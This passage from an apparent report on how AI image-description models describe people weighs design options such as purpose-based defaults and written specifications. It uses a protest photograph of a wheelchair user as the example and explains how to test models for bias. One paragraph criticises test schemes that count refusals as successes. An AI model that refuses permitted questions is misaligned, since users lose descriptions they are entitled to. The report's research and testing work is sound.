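| Defaults by purpose | The speaker, in a wheelchair, in front of a crowd with "Access now" placards | Robin is speaking into a microphone from a wheelchair. Robin has short grey hair, and the crowd behind has placards that read "Access now". | The applicant speaks into a microphone at an event with a crowd. |
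| Reader's and subject's settings | Robin Hale, a disabled woman with short grey hair, speaks in front of a crowd with "Access now" placards. | Robin is speaking from her wheelchair. She has short grey hair, and the crowd's placards read "Access now". | Robin Hale speaks into a microphone at an event with a crowd. |

The first three options give the same description everywhere because none of them depends on what the picture is for. The annotators' version is accurate and would work well on the news page. It is harmful in the hiring tool because it draws the recruiter's attention to a wheelchair, grey hair and a political cause, none of which shows how well Hale speaks in public.

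A model with a written specification can leave out details such as an applicant's wheelchair, but only if it identifies the task as part of a hiring decision. If a recruiter just types "describe this image", the model will probably mention the wheelchair. The developer of a hiring tool can instead set a default that doesn't depend on the recruiter's wording. Neither the specification nor the default helps if the recruiter looks at the photograph, so a careful developer might not let the tool accept photographs.

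The album shows the opposite problem. Hale's cousin already knows about the wheelchair and wants to hear what happened in Leeds, so "person, wheelchair, microphone, crowd" is a poor account of a relative's speech. A model following the written specification would treat the name as a likely guess, while one following the album default would accept it. The album caption would sound more natural, but it would be wrong if Hale took the picture and somebody else is speaking.

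| Option | Best evidence | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten captions | Invented detail in captions carried over to a retrained model | New training for each change; loss of true labels | Old associations remain in the pictures |
| Annotator instructions | Detailed guidelines raised agreement from about 73% to 94% on hate speech | Long guidelines and trained annotators | Annotators consistently apply a bad rule |
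| Blocked words and thresholds | Facebook kept gender words off its list | Readers lose information | Other words reveal the trait, or a refusal insults people who have it |
| Written specification | Training on preferred descriptions reduced speculation about disability | Continual training and testing | General values leave the choice of words open |
| Defaults by purpose | A real task made descriptions of rooms shorter and more factual | The software must learn the purpose | It guesses the purpose wrongly, or a user lies about it |
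| Reader's and subject's settings | Interviewees wanted their own words; app users disagreed about mood | Effort for users; a safe way to link words to a picture | Most strangers in photographs have no settings |

### How to test a model against the specification

Testers need a specific rule to check descriptions against. "Describe people respectfully" is too vague, but two testers applying "Don't state a gender unless the user, the page or text in the picture supplies it" should reach the same verdict on most descriptions.

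Paired images can show whether the model applies the rule equally. Testers take one photograph, change only the person's apparent gender, skin tone or age, and ask the model to describe each version. People should check the edits first, because software that changes someone's apparent gender may also change their smile or clothes. Also testing on real photographs would guard against results caused by the editing.

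Suppose testers make 200 pairs that differ only in skin tone. In $b$ pairs, the model mentions race only for the darker-skinned version, and in $c$ pairs only for the lighter-skinned one. If skin tone makes no difference, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

should usually fall between −2 and 2. With $b=30$ and $c=10$, $z$ is about 3.2, which is strong evidence of a difference. The test ignores pairs in which the model mentions race for both versions or for neither. So a model can pass while breaking a rule against mentioning race, and testers need to count the total number of mentions as well.

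The wording of the prompts matters too. Open-ended prompts reveal the model's default, and some should avoid the word "person" so that the model can't just repeat it. A forced choice between "man" and "woman" reveals which gender the model associates with the image, and adding "can't tell" as a third answer shows whether the model chooses that over guessing. Testers should also try requests for alt text, prompts in other languages and prompts that include a few human captions, to check that the default holds across them.

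Some test pictures should contain good evidence about the people in them, such as a badge that reads "she/her" or a caption that names the speaker. A model that still writes "person" for everyone is ignoring that evidence. OpenAI's early tests of GPT-4V counted refusals as successes, which hides this kind of failure. Tests should therefore separately count refusals to answer questions that the model should have answered.

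The three settings can also be used to test a model. It should describe the protest photograph differently for the news page than for the hiring tool, but within each setting, its choice of details shouldn't depend on the speaker's skin tone.

Trained annotators should check compliance using detailed guidelines, and their judgments should agree closely. Blind readers should rate how useful each description is, and disagreement between them is informative. They should be given the surrounding page or a stated purpose, since they may want different things from an advertisement and an album. Sighted checkers should judge accuracy separately, because blind readers often can't.

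The people shown should rate the descriptions too. Testers could recruit volunteers who provide their own photographs, the words they use for themselves and any details they would rather leave out. Transgender and non-binary people, people of color and disabled people should be well represented, because a small random sample might include very few people whom describers often get wrong.

Averaging the two sets of ratings would hide the conflict the specification has to settle. If blind readers give "an older woman" 5 out of 5 for usefulness and the person shown gives it 1, the average of 3 makes the phrase look mediocre. Developers should report both scores and look for wording that both groups rate reasonably well, such as "a person with grey hair and a long green dress".
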